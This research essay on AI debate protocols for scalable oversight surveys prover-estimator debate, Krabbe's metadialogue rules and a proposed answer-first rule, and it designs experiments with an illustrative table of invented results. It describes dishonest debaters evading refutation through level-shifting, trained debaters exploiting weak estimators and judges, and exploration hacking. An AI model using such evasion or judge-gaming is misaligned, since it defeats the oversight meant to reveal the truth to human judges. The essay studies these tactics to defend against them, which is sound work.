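*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues from that subclaim until it reaches one a human can judge.

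Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be right and that they can't all be right. Whichever step Alice picks is probably correct, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains very little. The protocol therefore allows Bob to answer that he doesn't know which step is wrong, using probabilities that can be scored.

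An honest Alice can win only if she can answer all her own subclaims correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. If two-thirds of studies support a drug and the claim is that most do, a quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 steps and fails when any one of them is wrong, ρ is 100. An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/100,000,000 for the 100-step argument.

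An honest Alice with only an unstable argument may therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and rejecting both is safer. They suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

The protocol has other limits. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so there can be only a few. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and Bob has to adapt to Alice's current strategy. The original main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

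*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with a protocol for the same class of problems. Alice answers each subclaim, and Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is to mistakes (ρ). If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. This would happen, for example, if she said exactly 50 of 99 papers supported her claim, since one mistake would overturn the majority. If ρ is within the limit, Bob randomly selects a subclaim to debate, using probabilities from the same calculation.

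If Alice's original answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching her. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking questions can do substantially better on these problems.

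Bob shifts levels when he complains that an argument is too sensitive, but a calculation determines whether his complaint is justified. The calculation is possible because the debaters agree in advance on how the subclaims combine to support the conclusion. In most ordinary arguments, the two sides would have to settle that first.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the only reported training experiment with prover-estimator debate, in which two copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, were trained on questions about long texts. The models didn't learn to reason truthfully, and instead exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou argue that scale isn't the only cause, but a model this small is a weak test. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained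 the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims, instead of using the original protocol's rewards.

Neither theoretical protocol solves the problem of ambiguous words. Both assume that every subclaim has a correct answer and that a human can give it once the subclaim is simple enough. "The iceberg's displacement increases" has no single correct answer until the debaters agree on what it means, so a practical version would still need a way to settle disputes about meaning.

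## Rules for disputes about the debate itself

Under the answer-first rule, a debater must answer before it complains about a word or a question, but the rule doesn't specify who decides whether the complaint is right. Some complaints are right, and an honest debater with no way to make them can lose a debate it should win. But if complaining carries no penalty, a refuted debater can always find something to complain about.

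### Krabbe's six rules

Krabbe proposes a procedure for such complaints in *Metadialogues*. It has six rules, for two parties who take turns and try to persuade each other:

1. After any ground-level move, the other party may challenge the move instead of replying to it. This opens a metadialogue about whether the move is permissible.
2. The challenger has to prove that the move is impermissible. The party that made the move only has to resist the proof.
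3. The challenger may use as a premise anything the two have already agreed about how to argue.
4. If the challenger wins, the other party takes the move back and pays the costs of the metadialogue. It may make a different move instead, but it may not retaliate by challenging the challenger's own last move.
5. If the challenger loses, the move stands and the challenger pays. Its next move must be on the ground level.
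6. The same rules apply to challenges at higher levels.

In the ice debate, the honest debater refutes the claim with two figures, 90 cubic centimetres before melting and 90 after. Suppose the dishonest debater challenges this refutation because nobody has defined "displacement". Before the honest debater has to define anything, the dishonest debater must show that the refutation is impermissible without a definition. If it fails, the fifth rule requires it to return to the two figures. This rule is probably the most useful one for AI debate, because evasion works only if the debater never has to return to the point it evaded.

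The challenger has a heavy burden of proof. In *Metadialogues And Meta-Arguments*, Finocchiaro quotes Krabbe's view that a critic must show why a move "cannot even prima facie be accepted as a serious contribution". Finocchiaro finds that a critic who alleges invalid reasoning must prove both that the argument is invalid and that its invalidity breaks a rule of this particular discussion. Historians, for example, often support a date with strong evidence that doesn't strictly prove it, and nobody thinks they have broken a rule. Similarly, a debater that says "You haven't measured anything" may be right, but it must still show that the debate requires measurements.

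Krabbe wants a penalty to discourage needless disputes about the debate itself, but he doesn't specify what it would be. It makes sense to penalize whichever side loses such a dispute, because a challenger can waste time by nit-picking and the other side can waste it by defending a move it should have withdrawn. Krabbe would reserve the penalty for fallacies, however, so a party could correct an unclear word without blame.

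### Climbing to escape a loss

Each side should be able to contest any move, but the other side needs some defence against nit-picking. Krabbe calls this the equity problem. He thinks his rules are fairly balanced because they give both sides the same rights and risks.

Krabbe is less satisfied with his treatment of infinite regress. Under the sixth rule, a party can challenge a move in the metadialogue, then a move in the dialogue about that challenge, and so on without limit. His example of a third level comes from a newspaper report of the International Whaling Commission's 2002 meeting in Japan. The members were supposed to discuss whaling, but they argued about whether Iceland could rejoin as a full member despite its reservations about the whaling ban, and then about whether to vote on that question. The chairman refused to hold a vote, delegates shouted "Yes" and "No" at each other,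 and Iceland stayed out.

The costs don't prevent this because, as Krabbe admits, a party that is about to lose a metadialogue can avoid paying by moving to the next level before the loss becomes apparent. His only advice to anyone who meets such an opponent is to abandon the dialogue, which an honest AI debater can't do without losing the debate.

Krabbe returned to the problem in *On How To Get Beyond The Opening Stage* (2006). He proposed keeping argument out of the opening stage. The parties could only offer, accept or reject terms, so a disagreement about terms couldn't grow into another full discussion. He accepts that later metadialogues could in theory go on forever, because real discussions always end. But a short AI debate makes evasion easier, since a debater with three turns left needs to move up a level only three times to avoid answering.

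The obvious solution is to forbid challenges above a certain level. Krabbe remarks that this "may work for machines", although for people it has "a ring of dogmatism". People who can't contest a ruling have to take it on authority. In AI debate, a ruling only has to help the judge reach the right answer, even if it doesn't convince the debaters. The designers can review rulings after the debate and correct the rules if they find mistakes.

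### Two systems with few levels

Krabbe describes a system by the logician J. D. Mackenzie (1979, 1981) with inner and outer rules. The inner rules define proper moves. The outer rules also let a party make an improper move without ruining the game, but the other party must then object. The improper move disappears, and the discussion continues under the inner rules without any argument about whether the move was improper.

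This would suit offences that a program can check, such as exceeding the word limit or misquoting the transcript. If the honest debater misquotes its opponent, the system can delete the quotation without discussion. But no program can look up whether a refutation depends on the meaning of "displacement". Another drawback is that the opponent breaks the outer rules by failing to object, so an honest debater could suffer for overlooking an offence. In AI debate, the software could raise the objection itself.

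*A formal framework for inter-agent dialogues* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) puts disputes about the dialogue into a separate control layer. The framework is for software agents that bargain, ask for information or try to persuade each other. Any agent can propose returning to the control layer at any time, and the agents decide there what kind of dialogue to hold next. When an inserted dialogue ends, the interrupted one resumes where it stopped.

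In their example, someone who wants to buy a used car asks which models the seller has. Instead of answering, the seller proposes returning to the control layer and asks there for a new dialogue about the buyer's budget. The buyer agrees and says $8,000. When the inserted dialogue closes, the original question is open again, and the seller names two Mazdas and a Toyota. The seller's move only delays the answer, because the system keeps track of the unanswered question, but at first it looks like a dodge.

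McBurney and Parsons assume that agents are reasonable and take part by consent. A debater rewarded for winning might propose a return after every refutation. The agents also use the control layer to debate whether a return is necessary, so the debater could stay there arguing about that question. Krabbe asks how to control the control layer and says he has no solution. AI debate could borrow the automatic resumption, but it shouldn't depend on the debaters' consent.

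### The dispute over costs

Some argumentation theorists object to penalties. In *How should one respond to fallacious moves?*, van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2009) consider what people should do after a fallacy if they could still have a reasonable discussion. In the strictest formal models, arguing is like a game in which anyone who makes an illegal move loses at once. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser prefer to treat the rules as means of resolving a disagreement, which allows people to repair the damage and continue. They object that the penalty in Krabbe's proposal doesn't solve the problem of a stalled discussion "in any theoretically motivated way".

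The objection probably reflects what pragma-dialectics requires of a rule. Van Eemeren writes in *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse* that each rule has to help with some problem inherent in resolving a disagreement. The obligation to defend a claim does this, because nobody can test a claim that its supporter won't defend. A fine doesn't help test a claim, and nothing in the theory determines how large it should be.

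In *Halting retreats to metadialogues*, Innocenti (2020) replies that people already impose such penalties and have reasonable ideas about why they work. The example is a 2014 online essay by the Kenyan writer Brenda Wambui, who wanted people to stop interrupting discussions of violence against women with the remark "not all men". The people who say this may see it as a fair correction of a generalization, but Wambui considers it a derailment. She argues that women already know that most men aren't rapists, and warns that anyone who continues will be penalized with anger and contempt. Wambui also takes a risk, because readers will resent her tone if they decide she is wrong. Innocenti argues that Wambui's willingness to take this risk gives readers a reason to think she is right.

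This is a single essay, which Innocenti chose as an especially good example, and the interruptions continued after it. It is stronger evidence that people understand and use costs than that costs are effective.

For AI debate, the objection is weaker for a different reason. If challenges carry no penalty, a debater in training will raise one whenever it has any chance of succeeding, so a penalty addresses a problem that the training method creates. The debater's incentives also give some guidance on how large the penalty should be. But part of the objection still holds, because a penalty doesn't establish whether a challenge is fair, and the outcome still depends on the ruling.

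Innocenti also points out that a metadialogue sets back even its winner, because it stalls the original discussion. In a debate with few turns, this delay could matter more than the fine.

### A proposed rule for AI debate

The following procedure combines these ideas. It is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it.

1. A debater may challenge a move or the question itself, once for each refutation it faces. It must name the fault, say which step fails because of it, and suggest a better wording if the dispute is about words.
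2. The challenger and its opponent each get 50 words for the dispute, on top of their ordinary allowance. Neither may challenge anything said in it.
3. A referee who isn't the judge decides whether the challenge succeeds before the debate continues.
4. If it succeeds, the opponent rewrites or withdraws the move. If the question was at fault, the referee supplies the missing detail or declares that the question has no answer. If the challenge fails, the challenger pays a cost and may not raise the point again.
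5. The debate then returns to the refuted claim. If the refutation still stands, or the opponent has repaired it, the claim's defender must answer it, concede it or withdraw the claim.

In the ice debate, the dishonest debater writes, "'Displacement' could mean a weight or a volume, so the refutation fails." The honest debater replies that its two figures hold under either meaning. The referee rejects the challenge, and the dishonest debater must either say what is wrong with one of the figures or give up the claim that the level rises.

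The same rule helps the dishonest debater when its complaint is justified. A challenge to the careless "as much" version of the refutation would succeed, and the honest debater would have to repair the refutation. The dishonest debater would still have to answer the repaired version.

The extra words are meant to stop a challenger from using up the honest debater's space, but they could also tempt debaters to present ordinary arguments as challenges. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser recount an exchange in the Canadian House of Commons in 1970, after Prime Minister Trudeau had said that a government plane would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. A member named Hees rose "on a point of order" to say that he had bought the plane and knew it could make the flight with the proper stops, which had nothing to do with order. A referee should delete such arguments before the judge sees them.

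A separate referee also keeps the judge from having to weigh an accusation and an answer at the same time. But the referee may be no more competent than the judge. In Plato's *Protagoras*, which Krabbe also discusses, Socrates and Protagoras quarrel about how long answers should be, and Hippias suggests appointing an umpire. Socrates objects that nobody is wiser than Protagoras, so they make the whole audience the umpire instead. Scalable oversight has the same difficulty, since there may be nobody present who knows more than the debaters. The referee at least has a narrower task than the judge. Deciding whether a refutation depends on one word is often easier than deciding which answer is correct, though it might not be in a long technical argument.

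An AI referee would be cheaper and could rule on every debate in a training run, but debaters might learn to exploit it as they exploit AI judges.

### How large should the penalty be?

Let g be what a debater gains if its challenge succeeds, c what it pays if the challenge fails, and p the probability of success. On average, a challenge brings in pg and costs (1 − p)c. It is worth making if pg > (1 − p)c, which means that

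p > c / (g + c)

Suppose g = 1, fair challenges succeed 80% of the time, and frivolous ones succeed 30% of the time. A debater then gains on average from a frivolous challenge only if c is below 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and from a fair one as long as c is below 0.8/0.2, or 4. Any c between 0.43 and 4 therefore discourages frivolous challenges without discouraging fair ones. A reasonable starting value is c = 1, at which a debater gains on average from any challenge that is more likely than not to succeed. Even then, the rule discourages fair objections that are hard to explain, since they may have only a 40% chance of convincing the referee.

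The range depends on how well the referee can tell fair challenges from frivolous ones. The table keeps g at 1.

| Referee | Fair challenges succeed | Frivolous challenges succeed | Costs that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 80% | 30% | 0.43 to 4 |
| Often fooled | 70% | 60% | 1.5 to 2.33 |
| Unable to tell them apart | 60% | 60% | None |
| More impressed by frivolous challenges | 50% | 60% | None |

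In the last case, a penalty between 1 and 1.5 does harm because it stops fair challenges but not frivolous ones. These success rates would probably also change during training, as debaters learn which frivolous challenges fool the referee and make more of them. A penalty that works at the start might therefore not work later.

Delay also narrows the range of fines that deter frivolous challenges but not fair ones. Suppose a dishonest debater gains 0.5 from any interruption, successful or not, because the judge starts to forget the refutation. A frivolous challenge then gains 0.3 + 0.5 on average before any fine, so the fine must exceed 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, to deter it. If the honest debater loses 0.5 from an interruption, even one it asked for, its fair challenges gain only 0.8 − 0.5 before any fine, and they stop being worthwhile when the fine reaches 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. The range shrinks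 from 0.43–4 to 1.14–1.5, and it disappears if the effect of delay exceeds about 0.56. A designer therefore has at least as much reason to keep interruptions short and show the judge the refutation again afterwards as to adjust the fine.

A refuted debater may also have very little to lose. Let a win be worth 1, and suppose the debater has a 5% chance of winning without a challenge and a 60% chance after a successful one. If the penalty for a failed challenge is to lose the debate, the debater risks 0.05 to gain 0.55, so it should challenge if its chance of success is more than about 8%. The penalty therefore has to be a deduction from the debater's reward, separate from the verdict. To deter a challenge with a 30% chance of success, the deduction would have to be more than about 0.24.

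The proposal penalizes only failed challengers, whereas Krabbe penalizes the loser on either side. If the loser's penalty goes to the other debater, a successful challenge brings in g + c instead of g, and challenging is worthwhile when p(g + c) > (1 − p)c. With the original figures, a penalty above 0.75 deters the frivolous challenges, and no penalty deters the fair ones. But honest debaters would be penalized for innocent ambiguities and might avoid explaining anything unfamiliar. And if frivolous challenges succeed more than half the time, no penalty deters them either.

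### Challenges to definitions in competitive debating

Debating competitions have long had to deal with disputes about words. In British parliamentary debating, the format of the World Universities Debating Championship, the first speaker for the motion defines it. Under the championship's traditional rules, the first opposing speaker may challenge the definition only if it is unreasonable, for example because it makes the motion true by definition. The challenger must show that the definition is unreasonable and offer an alternative.

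The duty to offer an alternative would be useful in AI debate. A debater that asks what "displacement" means would have to propose a meaning, and the honest debater could show that the refutation holds under that meaning too. The timing of rulings is less helpful, because adjudicators don't interrupt the debate to rule on a challenge, and the speakers may spend the rest of it arguing about two different motions. This is a good reason for a referee to rule immediately.

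Some school debaters learn to follow a challenge to the other side's definition with an "even if" argument, which answers the other side's case under that definition in case the challenge fails. This amounts to voluntarily following an answer-first rule.

Challenges are much less risky in American policy debate. A team can win the whole debate by showing that the other side's plan is off topic. If it fails, it normally loses only the speaking time it used, and it can drop the challenge in a later speech. If that time is worth 0.05 of a win, the formula above implies that a challenge is worth making when its chance of success is about 5% or higher. This may partly explain Elasky's observation that the most competitive debaters often don't debate the announced topic at all.

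### Settling the question in advance

Designers could avoid some challenges by clarifying the question before the debate. *On How To Get Beyond The Opening Stage* explains why this can't prevent all of them. Debaters don't know in advance which arguments will come up, so they can't tell when they have agreed on enough. Krabbe calls this the completion problem. To show how long preliminaries can take, Krabbe cites the Paris peace talks on Vietnam, where the parties argued for months about the shape of the table. The opposite danger, the fixity problem, is that parties who agreed on every premise and every form of argument would have more or less decided the outcome before the argument began.

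Krabbe's compromise is to settle a few matters at the start and leave the rest until they become relevant. In the ice debate, the debaters might agree that the water is fresh, but they needn't define "displacement" until an argument depends on it.

The OpenAI team had a similar idea for its experiments with human debaters. It didn't want the interpretation of a physics problem to decide debates, so it let debaters ask a "question-definer" what the problem meant, and those answers were final. The question-definer knew about as much physics as the judge and could read similar problems to see which simplifications were usual, but didn't see the debate or the correct answer. For example, a debater could ask whether the water was fresh, get a one-word reply and continue the debate.

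The question-definer doesn't see the debate, so a debater can't sway the reply by complaining about its opponent. This works only for disputes about the wording of the original question, because a referee who has to decide whether a refutation depends on a word must at least see the refutation.

### Letting debaters argue about which answer is better

For other disputes, the OpenAI team's later rules take the opposite approach to the procedure proposed here. A debater supports its answer with several smaller questions and answers, and the next round is about one of them. Each argument also includes an extra question about which of the two main answers is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. A debater can pick this question for the next round, so debaters can always dispute whether an argument supports its conclusion. There is no referee and no fine for losing the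 dispute.

The team added the question to deal with arguments whose parts are each true but mislead when combined. For example, the dishonest debater in the ice debate might say that the ice sinks lower when the air escapes, and that the ice alone then displaces more water. The honest debater can't deny either point, but it can choose the extra question and argue that these facts don't make "the level rises" the better answer, because the water displaced by the ice and the air together stays the same. Under a strict ban on meta-level points, the honest debater might have had nothing to attack.

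An evasive debater can choose the extra question too. It might concede both figures in the refutation and argue that the figures don't make "stays the same" the better answer unless "displacement" is defined. The honest debater then has a whole round, rather than 50 words, to show that the definition is irrelevant. But the number of rounds is limited, and the evasive debater will raise another question of the same kind in the next one.

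The team's small charge for each new round limits this regress. A party can postpone Krabbe's charges by moving the dispute up another level, but a debater incurs the team's charge as soon as it chooses where the debate goes next. If a successful challenge is worth 1, and fair and frivolous challenges succeed 80% and 30% of the time, as before, an upfront charge between 0.3 and 0.8 would deter frivolous challenges but keep fair ones worthwhile. This range is narrower than for a penalty on failure alone, because debaters with fair objections also incur the charge.

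Even when the judge only has to compare two answers, debaters can dispute what "better" means. A precise answer with many conditions may be better for an engineer and worse for someone who wants a yes or no, so the judge needs a standard before the debate starts.

Debaters can also gain by exaggerating their confidence. Suppose the honest debater thinks there is a 98% chance that a puzzle is about fresh water and says so, while its opponent says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever put more probability on the truth, the exaggerating debater wins 98% of the time. The OpenAI team proposed instead scoring debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. When the water is fresh, the exaggerating debater leads by only 0.02. When it isn't, the honest debater leads by 5.3, because it gave that possibility 2% and its opponent gave it 0.01%. The honest debater comes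 out ahead by about 0.09 on average, so admitting that the question is slightly ambiguous no longer puts it at a disadvantage.

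## Testing whether a rule works

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these rules helps a human judge after an evasion. The experiment proposed here would test the answer-first rule (answer, concede or withdraw before changing the level), but researchers could test the other rules in much the same way.

### Three kinds of debate, with and without the rule

Every debate is about a question with a known answer. In most of them the honest debater refutes the dishonest one, who then either gives a bad answer or evades by changing the level. Half the judges work under the rule. Comparing the four resulting conditions shows how much evasion misleads judges and how much of that effect the rule removes.

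These debates don't show whether the rule wrongly penalizes debaters for changing the level, because none of the debaters has a good reason to change it. The test therefore also includes debates in which the honest debater answers an objection by pointing out a real fault in the question or in its opponent's wording.

| What happens in the debate | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with a good rule |
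|---|---|---|
| The dishonest debater gives a bad answer | Baseline for a debate that stays on the point | About the same |
| The dishonest debater evades | Below that baseline, if evasion works | Higher |
| The honest debater raises a fair objection | Baseline for fair objections | No lower |

In the ice debate, the bad answer would be that the meltwater fills 98 cubic centimetres, and the evasion would be to demand a definition of "displacement". The fair objection would be that the level stays the same in fresh water but rises in sea water. The answer-first rule allows this objection because the objection narrows the claim, but judges who have just read a rule against changing the subject might penalize it anyway.

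Questions with real faults are easy to find in programming. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the 1,140 tasks in the benchmark BigCodeBench, mostly using AI models, and marked 552 as ambiguous. One task asks for a series as long as the number of days in a date range, counting both end dates. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the program that checks the answers accepts only nine. The team then repaired the faulty tasks, so researchers can compare each original with its repaired version. A debater who asks how to count the days is raising a fair objection to the original task, but is evading the question if the repaired wording already makes this clear.

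These faults also show that a "known" answer can be wrong. In debates held before the tasks were repaired, AI judges endorsed 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to faults in the tasks and tests. Someone who knows the subject should therefore check every answer and refutation before the experiment starts.

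### Keeping the comparison fair

The bad answer and the evasion should follow the same turns and have the same length. Liu and colleagues built their debates this way, rewriting only the later turns of the side with the manipulative style. Annotators who don't know the purpose of each debate can then apply the five-question test, and researchers can discard the replies the annotators disagree on.

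Speaking order needs balancing too. In the detective debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is larger than the expected effect of most rules.

Each judge should read only one debate, because a person who has seen three evasions will start looking for them. For the same reason, questions about evasion should come after the verdict. The answers could suggest whether a rule works by helping judges notice evasions or in some other way. In the detective study, only 30% of the judges could say which side had used a manipulative style. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time.

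The judges without the rule also need decent instructions. When Elasky and colleagues simplified one AI judge's instructions, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points of macro-F1 because the judge became much better at consultancy, while its performance on debate barely changed. A rule can likewise look good if the comparison group is confused about its task. It would be sensible to add a group that sees the refutation next to the reply but has no rule. If this group does as well as the group with the rule, the display is the better choice because it can't penalize anyone.

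### What to measure

The main outcome is the share of judges who choose the correct answer in debates that contain an evasion. Accuracy over all debates would hide the rule's effect if evasions were rare.

A rule may also hurt honest debaters who raise fair objections. Researchers should count how often judges or referees treat a fair objection as a breach, and how many more debates honest debaters lose when the rule is in force. These measures can differ because a judge may wrongly find a breach and still choose the right answer.

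Judges' time matters because a rule that doubles it halves the number of debates they can judge. Extra time could also be the cause of any improvement, in which case asking judges to read more slowly might work as well as the rule. Judges' confidence matters because a wrong judgment is worse when the judge is sure of it. Rahman and colleagues found that mainstream judges who stayed wrong still grew more confident, and that their confidence rose about twice as much after consultancy as after debate.

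If a referee decides whether a debater broke the rule, the experiment should include some deliberately wrong rulings. Judges may stop checking the argument once somebody else has given an opinion. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the AI judge gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67 to 82% when there was no critic, but in 16 to 31% when there was a critic in the transcript. Human judges might defer to a referee in the same way, and if all the rulings were correct, that deference would look like an improvement.

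### Why both kinds of error matter

A judge who accepts or rejects a proposed solution can err by endorsing a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues counted both kinds of error in 20 conditions (five pairs of models, each tested in four formats). Endorsements of wrong answers accounted for at least 70% of judge errors in 14 of the conditions.

Because the errors are so lopsided, a rule that made judges harsher on every debater would remove many of the common errors and add some of the rare ones. Total accuracy would rise, which would make the harm to correct answers easy to overlook.

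The total error rate can also stay almost the same while the mix of errors changes. Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge in the study, was wrong in 22.6% of cases when it saw only the solution and the critic's opening, and in 22.4% when it also saw the later speeches. But with the later speeches, it endorsed wrong solutions in 14.9% of all cases, up from 11.1%, and rejected correct ones in 7.5%, down from 11.4%. About a third of the solutions were wrong, so the share of wrong solutions it endorsed rose from roughly 32% to 43%.

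When two debaters defend fixed answers, every mistaken verdict endorses a wrong answer, so errors can't be divided into wrong endorsements and wrong rejections. A test should instead report verdicts for the dishonest debater after an evasion and verdicts against the honest debater after a fair objection. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong endorsements more harmful in training because they reward flawed reasoning, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. For rules about level shifts, that seems too lenient about verdicts against the honest debater, because honest debaters who keep losing after fair objections will learn not to raise them.

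### How many judges it takes

Suppose judges are right 60% of the time after an evasion, and the rule raises this to 75%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and at most a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist (the significance level). If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the number of independent judgements needed in each arm, with and without the rule, is

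n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. This gives n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 150.

Judgements of the same debate aren't independent, because a confusing debate misleads most of the people who read it. If m people judge each debate and their verdicts have a correlation of ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judges per debate and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 150 judgements become about 285.

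| Judges per debate | Judgements per arm | Debates per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 5 | 210 | 42 |
| 10 | 285 | 29 |
| 20 | 435 | 22 |
| 50 | 885 | 18 |

If the correlation is 0.1, an experiment needs at least 15 debates per arm, however many judges read each debate. A pilot study should check this assumed value, since a correlation of 0.3 would raise the required sample size from 285 to 555.

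The analysis has to use the same grouping. Elasky and colleagues estimate their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole tasks rather than individual verdicts. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.87% probability that debate reached the higher peak accuracy, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because they treated several solutions to one problem as independent.

A 15-point improvement may be optimistic. In the detective debates, logical fallacies moved verdicts by an estimated 7.1 points, which the study couldn't distinguish from zero with 369 judges spread over four styles. Detecting a rise from 60% to 67% would take about 740 independent judgements per arm, or 1,400 if ten judges rated each debate. Comparing several rules in one small experiment is therefore likely to be a waste of effort.

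Showing that a rule is harmless also takes a larger experiment than one might expect. If accuracy after fair objections doesn't fall significantly, the experiment may have been too small to detect a loss. Elasky and colleagues allow for this with the two pairs of models for which they detected no benefit from debate, concluding only that any benefit was smaller than about 3 to 5 points. If judges handle 80% of fair objections correctly, 285 grouped judgements per arm can rule out only losses of about 13 points or more. Ruling out a 10-point loss takes about 480 per arm, and ruling out a 5-point loss takes about 1,900.

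A reasonable plan would use 29 debates with bad answers, 29 with evasions and 48 with fair objections. Ten people would judge each debate with the rule and ten without it, for 2,120 judgements in total. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of their 400 participants for failing a question about the story or reading implausibly fast, so researchers should recruit about 2,300 people. At that study's rate of up to $5 for 15 minutes, this would cost around $11,500 before fees. Writing and checking 106 good debates would probably be harder than recruiting the judges. Like Liu and colleagues, the researchers should register their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance.

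### When debaters train under the rule

A rule can pass this test and still fail in practice, because scripted evasions don't change, while debaters in training may learn to get around the rule, as they might with a detector. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study, which tested styles they prescribed rather than any the models learned.

The next experiment should therefore train debaters from the same starting model, on the same questions and for the same number of steps, with the rule in some runs and without it in others. An AI judge would have to supply most of the rewards, since training needs far more verdicts than people can give. Researchers would save copies of the debaters at regular intervals, have them debate new questions with known answers, and compare the verdicts with those answers. People should judge a sample of these debates too, because a debater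 may learn tricks that work on only one kind of judge.

Here are some invented results for a rule that fails.

| | Before training | After training without the rule | After training with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutations met with a level-shifting evasion | 5% | 40% | 4% |
| Refutations unanswered for any reason | 20% | 55% | 52% |
| Correct verdicts | 75% | 58% | 59% |

The rule has almost eliminated level-shifting evasion, but debaters now leave refutations unanswered in other ways, and the judge's decisions are no better. Researchers who tracked only the forbidden behaviour would have called the rule a success. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues used to track their judge, would be a useful additional measure where the judge accepts or rejects single solutions.

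Each condition needs several runs, because two runs can drift apart by chance and adding judges doesn't fix that. Kenton and colleagues had three runs without a critic and four with one. They also matched each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training, which helps because a steady win rate between two debaters that train together may only mean that both are changing at the same speed. If a dishonest debater from late in training beats honest debaters from every stage, it has found something that they can't answer.

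Testing on new questions isn't enough to protect against learned tricks. In the DeepMind experiments, some solvers earned rewards from an AI judge and others earned them for matching reference answers. The rewards from the judge carried over better to new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. Level shifts would probably carry over too, since a debater can ask "What do you mean by that?" about anything.

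Evasion may also be absent because the debaters never tried it. Buhl and colleagues discuss exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. Or the run may simply have been too short. Researchers could start some runs with debaters they have instructed to evade and see whether training under the rule removes the habit. Kenton and colleagues did something similar when they told the solver to give wrong answers, and training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. The training set should also include questions with real faults, to show whether honest debaters stop pointing out those faults.

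### Average and worst cases

An average-case result describes how judges do on a typical set of debates, while a worst-case result describes how they do against the most effective strategy a debater can find. Carro and colleagues note that their experiment covers only the average case, because their debaters argued for fixed statements.

The average win rate across evasions can be far below the win rate of the most successful one. If a rule leaves four kinds of evasion winning 20% of debates and a fifth, equally common, winning 60%, evasions win 28% on average, but a debater trained to win will settle on the fifth. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), an early theoretical paper, proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, which is closer to what training selects for.

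Finding the worst case takes a deliberate search. Researchers could pay experienced debaters a bonus for every judge they mislead while the rule is in force. They could also adapt a check that Buhl and colleagues suggest for exploration hacking, keeping one debater fixed while continuing to train its opponent. Here they would keep the honest debater fixed and train the dishonest one to get around the rule.

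The most successful evasions need a second test with new judges. If 20 evasions each win 30% of the time and 50 people judge each one, the top scorer will appear to win about 42% of the time by luck alone. Even a careful search gives only a lower limit on how often an evasion can win, since a stronger debater may find a better one.

It's hard to say how good a worst-case result has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training, but not their systematic ones, and they don't know how low systematic error has to be. At a minimum, honest debaters should win more than half the time against every dishonest strategy, which is the threshold from the 2019 debates.

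### When to drop a rule

Researchers should decide before the experiment which results would count against a rule. Any of these should be enough to drop it, at least in the form tested:

- Judges do no better after an evasion than judges who simply see the refutation next to the reply, or who spend the same extra time without a rule.
- The rule costs more correct verdicts than it gains. If accuracy rises by 15 points after evasions and falls by 10 after fair objections, the rule does net harm once fair objections are more than one and a half times as common as evasions. Nobody knows the real proportions, so a rule that helps only under a favourable guess is a poor bet.
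- Honest debaters trained under the rule stop objecting to questions that really are faulty.
- Evasions become rarer during training, but judges' accuracy falls as fast as it does without the rule.
- A search finds an evasion that wins at least half of its debates under the rule, and closing the gap would mean banning fair objections too.
- Judges become more confident without becoming more accurate, or they accept wrong rulings that they would have questioned on their own.
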